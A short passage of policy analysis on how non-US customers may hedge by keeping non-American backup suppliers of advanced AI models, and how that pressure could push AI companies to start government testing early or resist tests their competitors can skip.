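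Customers outside the United States need a backup supplier that isn't American, because a second American supplier protects them from an order against one company but not from a rule that covers every advanced American model. Linthicum expected some of these customers to move gradually to domestic suppliers, though he thought Europe had no real competitor to the American models.

If hedging becomes common, a company that holds back a model for a month may lose more sales than it would today, because customers with two working suppliers can move their business quickly. The company would then have a stronger reason to start government tests early and to resist any test that its competitors can skip.
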